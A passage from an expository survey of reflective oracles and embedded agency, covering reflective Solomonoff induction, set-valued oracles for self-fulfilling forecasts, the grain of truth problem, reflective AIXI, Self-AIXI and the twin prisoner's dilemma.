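2. At stage k, write down a table of answer probabilities for the first k queries, in multiples of 2^(−k).
3. Run the programs concerned for k steps, with every possible outcome of their coin flips and oracle calls, and reject the table if it already breaks a rule.
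4. If the table passes, extend it to k + 1 queries, changing each old entry by at most 2^(−k−1). If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

A reflective oracle exists by the fixed-point theorem, and rounding its answers gives an acceptable table at every stage, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the search returns to it only finitely often. Each stage therefore eventually settles on a table, and these tables converge to a reflective oracle.

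Limit-computability guarantees only this convergence, and a table that has passed every test so far may still fail at a much later stage. The search is also enormous, since just ten queries with 1,025 possible values each allow about 10^30 tables.

A program that halts can also compute the tables at any fixed stage, so the original diagonal argument applies to them. Another program can run the search up to that stage, look up the entry about itself, and do the opposite of what the entry predicts. Later stages will correct the entry, but only the limit is right about every program. So the theorem shows that a reflective oracle is no higher than a halting oracle in the hierarchy of uncomputable objects, but it doesn't provide a usable predictor with a known margin of error.

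### A Solomonoff predictor inside its own class

A reflective oracle O lets us repeat Solomonoff's construction, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor first did in 2015. The hypothesis class now consists of the completed distributions of all programs that can call O. Each hypothesis ν still has weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

These weights are only lower semicomputable, and they may add up to less than 1. As with M, a program may then be unable to approximate the mixture's forecasts from below, because each forecast is a quotient of two rising estimates. Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a program Q that refers to itself. Q's completed distribution is denoted ξ. Given a history σ, Q does the following.

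1. It obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem.
2. It queries the oracle about itself to estimate ξ(σ), the probability that ξ assigns to the history so far.
3. For each possible next bit b, it approximates Σ w(ν) · ν(σb) / ξ(σ) from below, and it outputs b with that probability.
4. With the remaining probability, Q never halts, and the oracle divides this remainder between 0 and 1.

In step 2, Q needs only its own probabilities at earlier, shorter histories, which it gets by halving, without having to simulate itself. Q can now estimate the denominator from above and below, so it can approximate the quotient in step 3 from below.

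Completion can only add to the probabilities in step 3. The forecast ξ(b | σ) is therefore at least the quotient, and multiplying both by ξ(σ) gives

ξ(σb) ≥ Σ w(ν) · ν(σb).

So ξ dominates every hypothesis in the class. It also belongs to the class, since it is the completed distribution of a program that calls O. Programs in this class can obtain their predictor's forecasts to any accuracy by querying the oracle about Q, which programs in Solomonoff's class cannot do.

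The earlier machine that reads each forecast and prints the less likely bit can be written as a program Z. Z asks the oracle whether ξ's probability for a 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Z belongs to the class, so ξ's expected extra loss compared with Z is at most log₂(1/w(Z)) bits. Whenever ξ favours one bit, Z is certain to print the other, and ξ loses more than one bit. If Z has weight 2^(−200), this can therefore happen fewer than 200 times on average. Z can still avoid being predicted, but ξ learns to stop making confident forecasts about it and gives each bit a probability of exactly one half at all other steps.

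### Learning from rules that cover only part of the data

The realizability problem returns if no program with access to O generates the data. A person may know a rule for some of the bits but have no model of the rest. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), a PIBBSS research fellowship project, examines whether ξ learns such rules.

Kusum changes ξ's forecasts by some computable rule and compares the altered predictor with ξ. Programs with access to O can compute ξ's forecasts, so the altered predictor belongs to the hypothesis class and ξ dominates it. If the rule takes k bits to describe, the altered predictor cannot outperform ξ by more than k bits plus a constant on any sequence.

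An incomplete model, in Kusum's sense, gives a lower bound l(σ) and an upper bound u(σ) on the probability that the next bit is 1. It might keep this probability between 0.6 and 0.8 after two 1s in a row and set no limits elsewhere. The comparison predictor copies ξ when ξ's forecast is within the bounds and moves it to the nearest bound otherwise, so a forecast of 0.5 after two 1s becomes 0.6. If the true probabilities obey the bounds, each move helps on average, and a large total improvement would contradict dominance. Writing d(t) for the distance between ξ's forecast and the bounds at step t, Kusum proves that

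2 · E[Σ d(t)²] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) · ln 2,

where E is the expected value, K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the bounds, and C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the coding conventions. The bounds must be computable, but the process that produces the data need not be.

If K(l, u) + C were 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the bounds would be at most about 3,470. Nobody has calculated C, so the formula mainly shows how the error depends on the complexity of the rule. It also implies that the distance between the forecasts and the bounds tends to zero with probability 1. An appendix extends the theorem to events that depend on the next m bits, for any fixed m.

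In the special case where a rule determines certain bits exactly, the two bounds coincide at those bits. If the rule predicts infinitely many bits and is always right, ξ's probability for the predicted bits tends to 1, which unnormalized Solomonoff induction does not guarantee. Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give probabilities for selected bits. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether normalized Solomonoff induction learns such rules, and this is still open for the ordinary predictor.

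The comparison method also yields calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose ξ kept giving forecasts near 0.7, but only 60% of those bits turned out to be 1. A predictor that lowered these forecasts slightly would outperform ξ by a margin that grew without limit, contradicting dominance. Kusum proves that the average difference between outcome and forecast tends to zero within any range of forecasts that ξ uses often enough, with less weight given to forecasts near the edges of the range. This holds for every sequence, including those that no program with access to O could print. Demski and Garrabrant had warned that a Bayesian agent may lose calibration when none of its hypotheses is true. The reflective class avoids this particular failure because it contains corrected versions of its own predictor.

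### Storing the whole class in one predictor

Kusum also considers the reverse question of whether ξ's forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class. Dominance alone doesn't guarantee this. For any distribution that gives every finite string a positive probability, Kusum constructs another whose probabilities are always within a factor of two of the original's, but which contains a sequence of bits that no program could extract from the original.

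An altered version of ξ does contain the whole class. Each pair of a hypothesis and a history has its own string in the list 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Any sequence passes through at most one of these strings, since each ends at the sequence's first 0. If the hypothesis gives probability p to a 1 after that history, the altered predictor's forecast at the pair's string is 1/3 + p/3. Multiplying this forecast by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers p. For example, a p of 0.6 becomes a forecast of about 0.533.

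The change affects at most one forecast in any sequence and reduces its probability by a factor of at most 3, so it adds less than 1.6 bits to the total log loss. The new predictor still dominates the class and belongs to it, and a program with access to its forecasts can compute every hypothesis. But most of these forecasts concern histories that will never occur, so observing the forecasts it makes in practice would not be enough to recover the class. It is unknown whether every hypothesis can also be computed from the forecasts of the original ξ, without the added code.

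### Many oracles fit the definition

Unlike D, the program S does what the oracle predicts. It queries the oracle on whether S outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, S always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering no is equally consistent. Answering by a fair coin flip also works, because S then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The definition of a reflective oracle permits all three and gives no reason to prefer one. The search for a limit-computable oracle will settle on an answer that depends on the order in which it lists the queries and tries the tables.

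If S receives a growing history and repeats its query at each step, the oracle can answer yes or no independently each time, so for any infinite sequence of bits, some reflective oracle makes S print that sequence. Wyeth and colleagues make the same point with a program that never halts, which the oracle can complete in any way. They conclude that every probability distribution over sequences belongs to the class of some reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are therefore not limit-computable.

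The predictions of the predictor ξ also depend on the oracle. With one oracle, ξ learns that S prints only 1s, and with another, that S prints only 0s. It is right in both cases because S uses the same oracle as ξ. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle likewise determines which one the players reach. If the predictor and the program used different oracles, the guarantees would no longer apply, because the program might be outside the predictor's class.

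Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that separate agents share an oracle. They consider it more reasonable when a single agent uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings. The theorems can also apply when the world contains no oracle. Any process whose probabilities a program can calculate to any chosen accuracy belongs to the class of every reflective oracle, so ξ learns to predict it whichever oracle we pick. Whether anything else belongs to all of these classes is an open question.

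### Answering with a set of probabilities

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) addresses the same problem of multiple consistent answers for public forecasts, which change events because people read them. The proposal comes from work on AI systems meant to predict without pursuing goals. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, a system that chooses one also determines which outcome occurs.

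Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will see the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that answer correct. Heitzig suggests that the oracle report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. For any set C, let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces C. The empty set stands for no answer, so f(∅) is the probability of success without a forecast.

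It would be too weak to require only that f(C) belong to C. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass this test and have no members in common, so there is no smallest acceptable set, and the useless answer "anywhere from 0 to 1" passes as well. Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down and act on only part of it:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

Enlarging C adds subsets, so the right-hand side never shrinks. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a rule has a smallest fixed point, which the oracle reports. Unlike Kakutani's theorem, it requires neither convexity nor a limit condition, and it identifies a particular solution. One can build the set by starting with f(∅) and repeatedly adding the reactions to every subset found so far, taking limits where necessary.

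Suppose the founder's chance without a forecast is 0.4. Repeatedly announcing the latest estimate would lower the estimate towards 0.1, because 0.4 is below the tipping point at 0.8. If reports must be intervals, and the reaction to an interval never falls outside the reactions to the single numbers in it, the answer is the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. In Heitzig's numerical version, wide ranges also unsettle the founder, and the smallest set consists of the values from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered points up to 0.40. Neither answer includes 0.8 or 0.9, although either forecast would come true if announced.

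Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every self-fulfilling number, which here gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. People still have to judge which rule to use, but they do so in advance instead of leaving the choice to the system. The smallest set also depends on f(∅), because a founder who started above 0.8 would get a report near the top of the scale.

Sets of this kind cannot simply replace the answers of a reflective oracle. S cannot continue without a yes or a no, so we would have to specify what it does when it receives a set. For D, a set would also lose information. Suppose D outputs 0 when the middle of the announced range is at least one half, outputs 1 when it is lower, and flips a fair coin if it gets no answer. The smallest consistent set is then {0, 1/2, 1}, while a reflective oracle gives exactly one half. Heitzig's oracle must also estimate the reaction to every set it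 might announce. It announces only one, so the outcome cannot show whether its other estimates were right.

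## Bayesian agents that model equally powerful agents

The predictor ξ of the previous section only observes a sequence. A player in a game also acts, and its opponents choose their moves by predicting what it will do. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which such players learn to predict one another.

### The grain of truth problem

Suppose several players repeat the same game forever. Each player sees everyone's past moves and knows her own payoffs, but not the others' strategies. A strategy gives probabilities for a player's next move after every possible history of play. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might use, updates it as she sees their moves, and plays whatever maximizes her expected discounted payoff, in which later payoffs count for less.

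As Wyeth and colleagues recount, Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. More precisely, for any margin ε, play eventually resembles that of an ε-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by such a change.

Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a grain of truth. It is hard to ensure because the other players are maximizing too. If every player's prior covers the same class of strategies, the best responses to those priors must also belong to the class for each player to have a grain of truth. But finding a best response usually takes more computing power than running any strategy in the class, just as AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses. The grain of truth problem is to find a large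 class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that class.

Small classes of this kind are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the lone cooperator gets 0. The class consists of the grim-trigger strategies g(0), g(1), g(2), …, g(∞). The strategy g(t) cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. After any defection the opponent will keep defecting, so the best response is to defect as well. Before that, the player only has to choose when to defect first, if ever, and each choice gives a grim-trigger strategy in the class.

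For example, suppose each step of delay reduces the value of a payoff by a tenth. A player believes that her opponent will defect from the next step on with probability q, and otherwise will never defect first. Defecting now is worth 3.25 to her, and cooperating until the opponent defects is worth 7.5 − 4.725q. She therefore defects now if q is above about 0.9 and cooperates if it is lower. (Waiting one step and then defecting is never best.) Whatever their priors, the players eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever.

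This class covers only one game, which the players must know. Leike and colleagues point out that the class loses this property if it also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After a defection, a player's best response may now be to cooperate once more to find out whether the opponent will return to cooperation, and no strategy in the enlarged class does that. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability.

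### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives AIXI and its environments access to the same reflective oracle O. An environment is now a program that reads the history and the agent's latest action, may call O, and outputs a percept.

Some of these programs hang, so the agent needs a way to run their completed versions. In the previous section's example, where the completed probability of a 1 was 0.3, the oracle answered no, yes, no, no as the search narrowed, which gives the first four binary digits of 0.3 (0, 1, 0, 0). A program that returns the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. This program halts with probability 1, even if the original never halts.

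The agent updates on its evidence by drawing an environment from its prior and using the oracle O to calculate the probability of the percepts so far in that environment, given the actions taken. It keeps the environment with that probability and otherwise draws again. The environment it keeps is a random draw from its posterior, so a program with access to O can produce percepts with exactly the probabilities that the agent's Bayesian mixture assigns them.

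The agent then plans as AIXI does. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later ones count for less, so cutting off the tree of futures at a distant step changes its value only slightly. A program with O can therefore calculate the value V of each action to any accuracy. As with AIXI, such estimates cannot settle ties, so the agent leaves the comparison to the oracle. For two actions α and β, let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

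(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes α if the answer is yes and β otherwise. If α has value 0.7 and β has value 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are then optimal. An agent with more than two actions can compare each new one with the best so far.

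Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stated that a program with O can carry out an optimal policy in this way, and Leike and colleagues proved it for every environment in the class. An environment that contains a copy of the agent is therefore also a program that calls O, so it is among the agent's hypotheses. Standard AIXI is outside its own class because it must maximize exactly, but here one call to O completes that maximization. The resulting policy may be random when actions tie. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but programs with O typically cannot compute them.

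### Nash equilibrium from oracle calls

Players who know the whole situation, including each other's source code, have nothing to learn. Fallenstein and colleagues model the players' world as a program that runs every player's program and returns an outcome. Each player evaluates her acts causally, by replacing her own program's output with 0 or 1 and leaving the other programs unchanged. She then uses a single oracle query, like the one above, to compare the two expected utilities.

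Anna and Ben, who earlier tried to predict each other by Solomonoff induction, were playing matching pennies. Anna gets 1 if their bits match, and Ben gets 1 if they differ. Let a and b be the probabilities that Anna and Ben play 1. Anna's expected payoff is b if she plays 1 and 1 − b if she plays 0, so her program E outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2, which equals b. For Ben, the corresponding probability is 1 − a.

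If b were above one half, the oracle would have to make Anna play 1. Ben's probability 1 − a would then be 0, so the oracle would make him play 0 and b would be 0, a contradiction. If b were below one half, Anna would play 0 and Ben would play 1, so b would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So b is one half, and a must be one half too, since otherwise Ben would play one bit for certain. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle rather than the players, because the oracle randomizes its answers when both queries are exactly at the threshold.

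The same thing happens in other games. In a Nash equilibrium, a player never takes an act when a better one is available, and randomizes only between equally good acts. The oracle's rules impose these conditions on the players' queries. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on those queries. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle.

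Two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma still both defect because they reason causally. Agents that treat their own action as evidence about what their copies will do can reach other equilibria, which the next section describes.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the existence result to multi-step games in which players may have private observations. By Kleene's theorem, each program can obtain a description of all the players, treat the other players and the game as a single environment, and play a best response to it. The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that its strategies are optimal even after histories that never occur.

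### Learning an opponent's strategy

Kalai and Lehrer's players have only a prior over each other's strategies. Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem for these players by using the class of all strategies that programs with access to O can carry out. If a program might run forever, O completes its strategy. The class includes every computable strategy, deterministic or randomized.

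The prior is a single strategy, ζ. Wyeth and colleagues build ζ the same way as the predictor ξ, with a player's moves in place of the bits. Like ξ, it belongs to its class and dominates it, so they call it a dominant strategy. ζ is a forecast of an opponent's play and may be a poor way to play, so the term doesn't have its usual game-theory meaning of a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

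Each player expects every opponent to follow ζ and plays a best response. A program with access to O can compute this best response from the known game and ζ, using a query to break ties. The best response therefore belongs to the class, and the other players' forecasts give it positive weight. Every player thus has a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. With probability 1, play from some time onward follows nearly the same probabilities as in an ε-equilibrium.

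Maximizers that are free to use fixed rules can still end up playing randomly. This happens in matching pennies when Anna and Ben each care only about the next round. Late in the game, each player's forecasts are close to the other's true probabilities. If Anna's forecast that Ben will play 1 were above one half, she would play 1 for certain. Ben's forecast that she will play 1 would then be close to 1, so he would play 0 for certain, and Anna's forecast should be close to 0, which contradicts the assumption that it is above one half. A forecast below one half leads to a similar contradiction. Eventually both forecasts must therefore be exactly one half, where the oracle randomizes.

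Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion followed immediately from their own results. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, correct this claim. The earlier paper constructed a class of environments, but not the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires, and it didn't prove that the theorem's conditions held. It also said that all players must know that the others are Bayesian. The players do have to be Bayesian maximizers, but they don't have to know this about each other.

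### When the players do not know the game

Bayesian players who don't know the rules of their game can get stuck on one policy, even with a grain of truth. The cause is a dogmatic prior, a kind of bad prior that Leike and Hutter studied for AIXI. It gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this prior keeps to the policy as long as the policy earns some reward, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

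Leike and colleagues apply this to matching pennies. With suitable dogmatic priors, Anna repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0 forever while Ben always plays 1, so Anna wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing strategy, Anna by always playing 1 or Ben by repeating 0, 0, 1, but each expects disaster if they deviate. They never reach an equilibrium, although both priors give positive weight to the truth.

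Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores more. The player repeats these steps:

1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment until only a small fraction of the remaining discounted weight lies further ahead. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth and the fraction is 1%, this takes 44 steps.
3. Draw again, using fractions that shrink towards zero over time.

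If Ben assigns the disaster hypothesis a posterior probability of 99%, about one draw in a hundred comes from the other environments. Some of these draws will lead him to break his routine, and he will see that nothing terrible happens. In every environment of the reflective class, the expected difference between the best achievable future value and the value the Thompson sampler achieves tends to zero.

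For each player, the game and the other players together form an environment in this class. Wyeth and colleagues conclude, as Leike and colleagues had, that if every player uses Thompson sampling, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players need not know at the start that other players exist. They generally don't learn what would happen after histories they never visit, so the equilibrium need not be subgame perfect.

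In the 2025 version, Wyeth and colleagues add the requirement that the prior's weights sum to 1 and that a program can calculate them to any accuracy. The usual weights 2^(−K) sum to less than 1. Leike and colleagues had called this unimportant when they defined their mixture, but it matters for Thompson sampling because a player who draws from such weights sometimes draws no environment.

The guarantee also ignores losses that the player can no longer repair. The exploration that corrects Ben's false fear of disaster would also lead him into a real one. If his experiment did lead to zero reward forever, the best achievable value afterwards would be zero, and so would his own, so he would count as optimal from then on.

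### How the construction escapes two impossibility theorems

John Nachbar proved, in papers of 1997 and 2005, that no class of strategies can have four properties together in games like matching pennies. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize them, the properties are:

- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry.** The class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the moves.
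- **Purity.** For any random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that only makes moves to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency.** Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows how these conflict. Suppose Anna has a nearly best response in the class. Purity lets us look for a deterministic version of it. Caution and symmetry then let Ben work out Anna's next move and play the opposite, so that she loses every round. Learnability means that Anna comes to predict this Ben, and she could win every round by matching him, so her deterministic strategy was far from a best response.

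The reflective class lacks purity. Given a list of all programs that can call O, a contrary strategy can query the oracle at step t about what the t-th program would do after the current history, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list. At the step matching its position, the oracle's answer about it is certain, so the contrary strategy gives the deterministic strategy's move a probability of zero. Therefore, no deterministic strategy in the class can stay within the moves that the contrary strategy might make.

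In their 2001 theorem, Dean Foster and Peyton Young remove the exact ties by adding a small random real number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. With probability 1, no two of a player's acts then ever have exactly equal values, so rational players never randomize. In matching pennies, players who don't randomize either fail to predict each other or pass up a sure win.

The premise that payoffs can be arbitrary real numbers fails here. The reflective class is countable, so a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution is almost certainly one that no program in the class can compute. For payoffs that programs can compute, the oracle can produce the ties. Suppose Anna's reward for matching on 1 is 1.01 instead of 1. If she cares only about the next round, she is indifferent only when her forecast that Ben will play 1 is exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. Her forecast comes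 from a mixture that includes programs that hang, and the oracle determines how they are completed. Wyeth and colleagues argue that this gives the oracle enough influence to make the two values equal. The argument doesn't cover players whose payoffs contain noise that no program can reproduce, so Foster and Young's result still holds for them.

### One oracle and unlimited time

The theorems rely on the doubtful assumption that all players share an oracle. Consider two drivers who must choose the same side of the road. With one reflective oracle, both keep left, and with another, both keep right. If Anna uses the first and Ben the second, each is certain that the other will choose the same side, and both are wrong. Over repeated meetings, Anna could learn that Ben always keeps right, because a simple program does the same. In a richer game, Ben's moves might keep depending on his oracle in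 ways that no program with Anna's oracle can reproduce, and her prior would then contain no grain of truth.

Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a common oracle might be a reasonable model for members of one culture, or for subagents within one mind. They also see no convincing reason for a Bayesian to play an equilibrium strategy from the start. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player whose opponent has usually chosen rock in similar games might naturally choose paper.

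Reflective AIXI also weighs infinitely many programs and plans through every possible future. When they presented it, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. If the oracle is limit-computable, the players' strategies are too, but they are no easier to use in practice than the oracle. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant, which answers questions only about programs that call the same oracle and halt soon enough. Its author thought the variant could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl but did not construct one.

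Even with a perfect oracle, the convergence theorems don't establish how long learning takes. Dominance limits the total loss from surprises but not their timing. The grim-trigger strategy g(t) with t = 10^100 has a very short program, so a simplicity prior gives it substantial weight. For the first 10^100 steps, an opponent who keeps cooperating cannot distinguish it from a strategy that will cooperate forever.

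## Agents that treat their own actions as something to predict

Reflective AIXI belongs to its own hypothesis class, but it still plans as AIXI does. It assumes it will take the best available action at every future step, so it never has to predict what it will do. Several newer agents drop this assumption and predict their own later actions from experience, just as they predict percepts.

### One choice, then a forecast

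In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined such an agent and called it Self-AIXI. It has two Bayesian mixtures. The mixture ξ covers environments and learns from percepts, while the mixture ζ covers policies the agent might be running and learns from the agent's past actions. For a history h and a possible next action a, let

Q(h, a) = expected value of r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …, given h and a.

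Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, ξ supplies the percepts, and ζ supplies every action after a. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q, so it maximizes only at the present step.

The design follows game-playing programs such as MuZero, which search ahead for a good move and then train a model to predict the result of the search. Self-AIXI's self-model, ζ, plays a similar role. At first ζ forecasts the agent's actions poorly, and the agent improves on the forecast by choosing one action well. As ζ is updated on these improved actions, its forecasts begin to include them, and the agent then improves on the new forecasts. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. Self-AIXI's approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

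*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) shows how AIXI and Self-AIXI can differ with an example called "sink or swim". An agent on an island can stay or jump into the water, where it can either swim to a better island or sink and drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.6, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. AIXI values jumping at 1 because it assumes that it will then swim. Self-AIXI values jumping at the probability ζ gives to swimming after a jump. If that probability is 0.3, Self-AIXI stays.

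### What the convergence proof requires

Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. More precisely, the expected difference between the highest value any policy could achieve and the value Self-AIXI achieves, both calculated under ξ, tends to zero.

The true environment must belong to ξ's class, and Self-AIXI's own policy must belong to ζ's class. ζ then learns to predict the agent's actions. Once ζ accurately predicts the next action, it already predicts the best choice, so one step of maximization adds almost nothing.

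This doesn't yet make the agent's policy nearly optimal, because a better policy may need several coordinated actions. The proof therefore adds a condition called "sensible off-policy". Define the shortfall as the difference between the best achievable value and the value of behaving as ζ predicts. The condition compares the largest expected shortfall that any single action could lead to with the expected shortfall after the actions the agent really takes. From some time onward, the first must be at most 1 + α times the second, for some α with γ(1 + α) < 1. If one step of maximization then gains less than β on average, the expected shortfall is less than

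β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this is about 18β, so the shortfall vanishes as β does.

Sink or swim violates the condition. When ζ gives swimming a probability of 0.3, jumping leads to a shortfall of 0.7, while staying leads to one of at most 0.4. The ratio is at least 1.75, but with γ = 0.9 the condition requires a ratio below about 1.11. The agent stays, ζ correctly predicts that it will stay, and the agent never finds out that it would have swum. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except for some exotic classes, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that Solomonoff mixtures do not satisfy it.

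Catt and colleagues also did not construct a class containing Self-AIXI's own policy. Adding the policy to ζ's class may not work, because the addition changes ζ, which can change the best action and so give the agent a new policy that may still be missing. Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle. If ζ covers every policy that programs with the oracle can carry out, it covers Self-AIXI's own policy, for the same reason that reflective AIXI belongs to its class.

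Wyeth and colleagues also correct the formula in which Catt and colleagues write Q as a weighted sum over policies. The original weights are each policy's probability before the action a, but a is evidence about which policy the agent is running, so the correction updates the weights on a. Suppose ζ contains two equally likely policies. One jumps and swims, and the other stays ashore but would sink if it were in the water. Under the old weights, jumping has a value of 0.5, so the agent stays. Under the updated weights, jumping has a value of 1, because only the swimmer jumps. Wyeth and colleagues say that Catt and colleagues probably intended the updated weights, and that the old ones would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist. Wyeth and colleagues leave the off-policy condition unchanged.

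### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI learns about its policy from its actions and about its environment from its percepts, but no information passes between its two mixtures. Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, replace these mixtures with a single one. Each hypothesis in it is a universe λ, which assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. A universe therefore specifies both a policy π for the agent and an environment ν, which may contain other agents. Joint AIXI used the same kind of prediction.

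The agent's forecasts come from the mixture ρ = Σ w(λ) · λ. When the agent takes an action a, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

Conditioning on an action gives more weight to the universes that made it likely, and so to their predictions about the next percept. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these updated predictions, which Meulemans and colleagues call an embedded best response. This rule is evidential, whereas a causal version would update the weights on percepts only.

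The agent's beliefs are decoupled if w(λ) = w(π) · w(ν) for every universe, so that knowing the policy would reveal nothing about the environment. In that case, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Otherwise its beliefs are coupled, and the degree of coupling for a universe is

S(λ) = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ].

Suppose the agent and its opponent each either always cooperate or always defect, with probability one half each. The agent gives probability 0.45 to both cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting and 0.05 to each mismatch. If the two choices were independent, each combination would have probability 0.25, so S is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits, for a matching universe. The bound on the agent's total prediction loss falls from 2 bits to about 1.15 if the players match, and rises to about 4.3 if they don't. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, averaged over universes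 weighted by the prior, the coupled mixture predicts at least as well as the decoupled one with the same separate probabilities for policies and environments.

Coupling makes sense when agents resemble one another, for example because they share genes, run the same AI model, or have found the same solution independently. A simplicity prior also favours coupling. Two unrelated policies of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, while two copies of one such policy take 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to reuse it. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that a Solomonoff prior over universes is always coupled.

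This comparison is between individual universes, however. There are many unrelated policies, and their weights add up. If the instruction to copy takes 10 bits, the odds that the other agent is a copy start at roughly 1 to 1,000 against all the alternatives together, however complex the policy is. The simplicity prior therefore gives copies a non-negligible initial probability, but its size depends on how the programming language expresses copying.

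To have a grain of truth, the class of universes must include universes that contain the maximizing agent itself. One way to achieve this is to let all universes call a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that it exists. Its oracle answers questions about the probabilities of a single mixture over all programs that call this same oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not restore the probability that a program loses by hanging. Programs must also limit how many times they call the oracle before each output bit. This places a restriction on agents that reflective oracles avoid, because they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead before relying on their self-forecast. Agents must also all share one prior, which reflective oracles do not require.

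### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, and lone defection 3 against 0. Let c be the agent's probability that the other player is an exact copy, and let p be the probability that the other player cooperates if it is not a copy. If the agent's own action doesn't change c or p, the expected payoffs are

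Cooperate: 2c + 2(1 − c)p

Defect: 1 + 2(1 − c)p.

Cooperating is better whenever c is above one half, whatever p is. With p = 0.5, the payoffs are:

| Belief about the other player | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (c = 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Copy with probability 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Copy with probability 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Certainly a copy (c = 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Meulemans and colleagues show how two copies could come to cooperate without being told that they are copies. The agents play repeatedly, each cares only about the current round, and both start with the same prior. It gives probability α to the other player's being a copy and 1 − α to its policy's being a separate random draw from the same distribution. Let m(k) be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution defects for the first k rounds against an opponent that also defects. If both players have defected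 k times, one draw explains the record under the copy hypothesis, but the alternative needs two. By Bayes' rule,

c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m(k)).

Suppose α is 0.2 and m(k) is 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21 after one, two and three rounds. Then c rises from 0.2 to 0.31, 0.43 and 0.54. Both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. Their matching moves after that can only raise c further.

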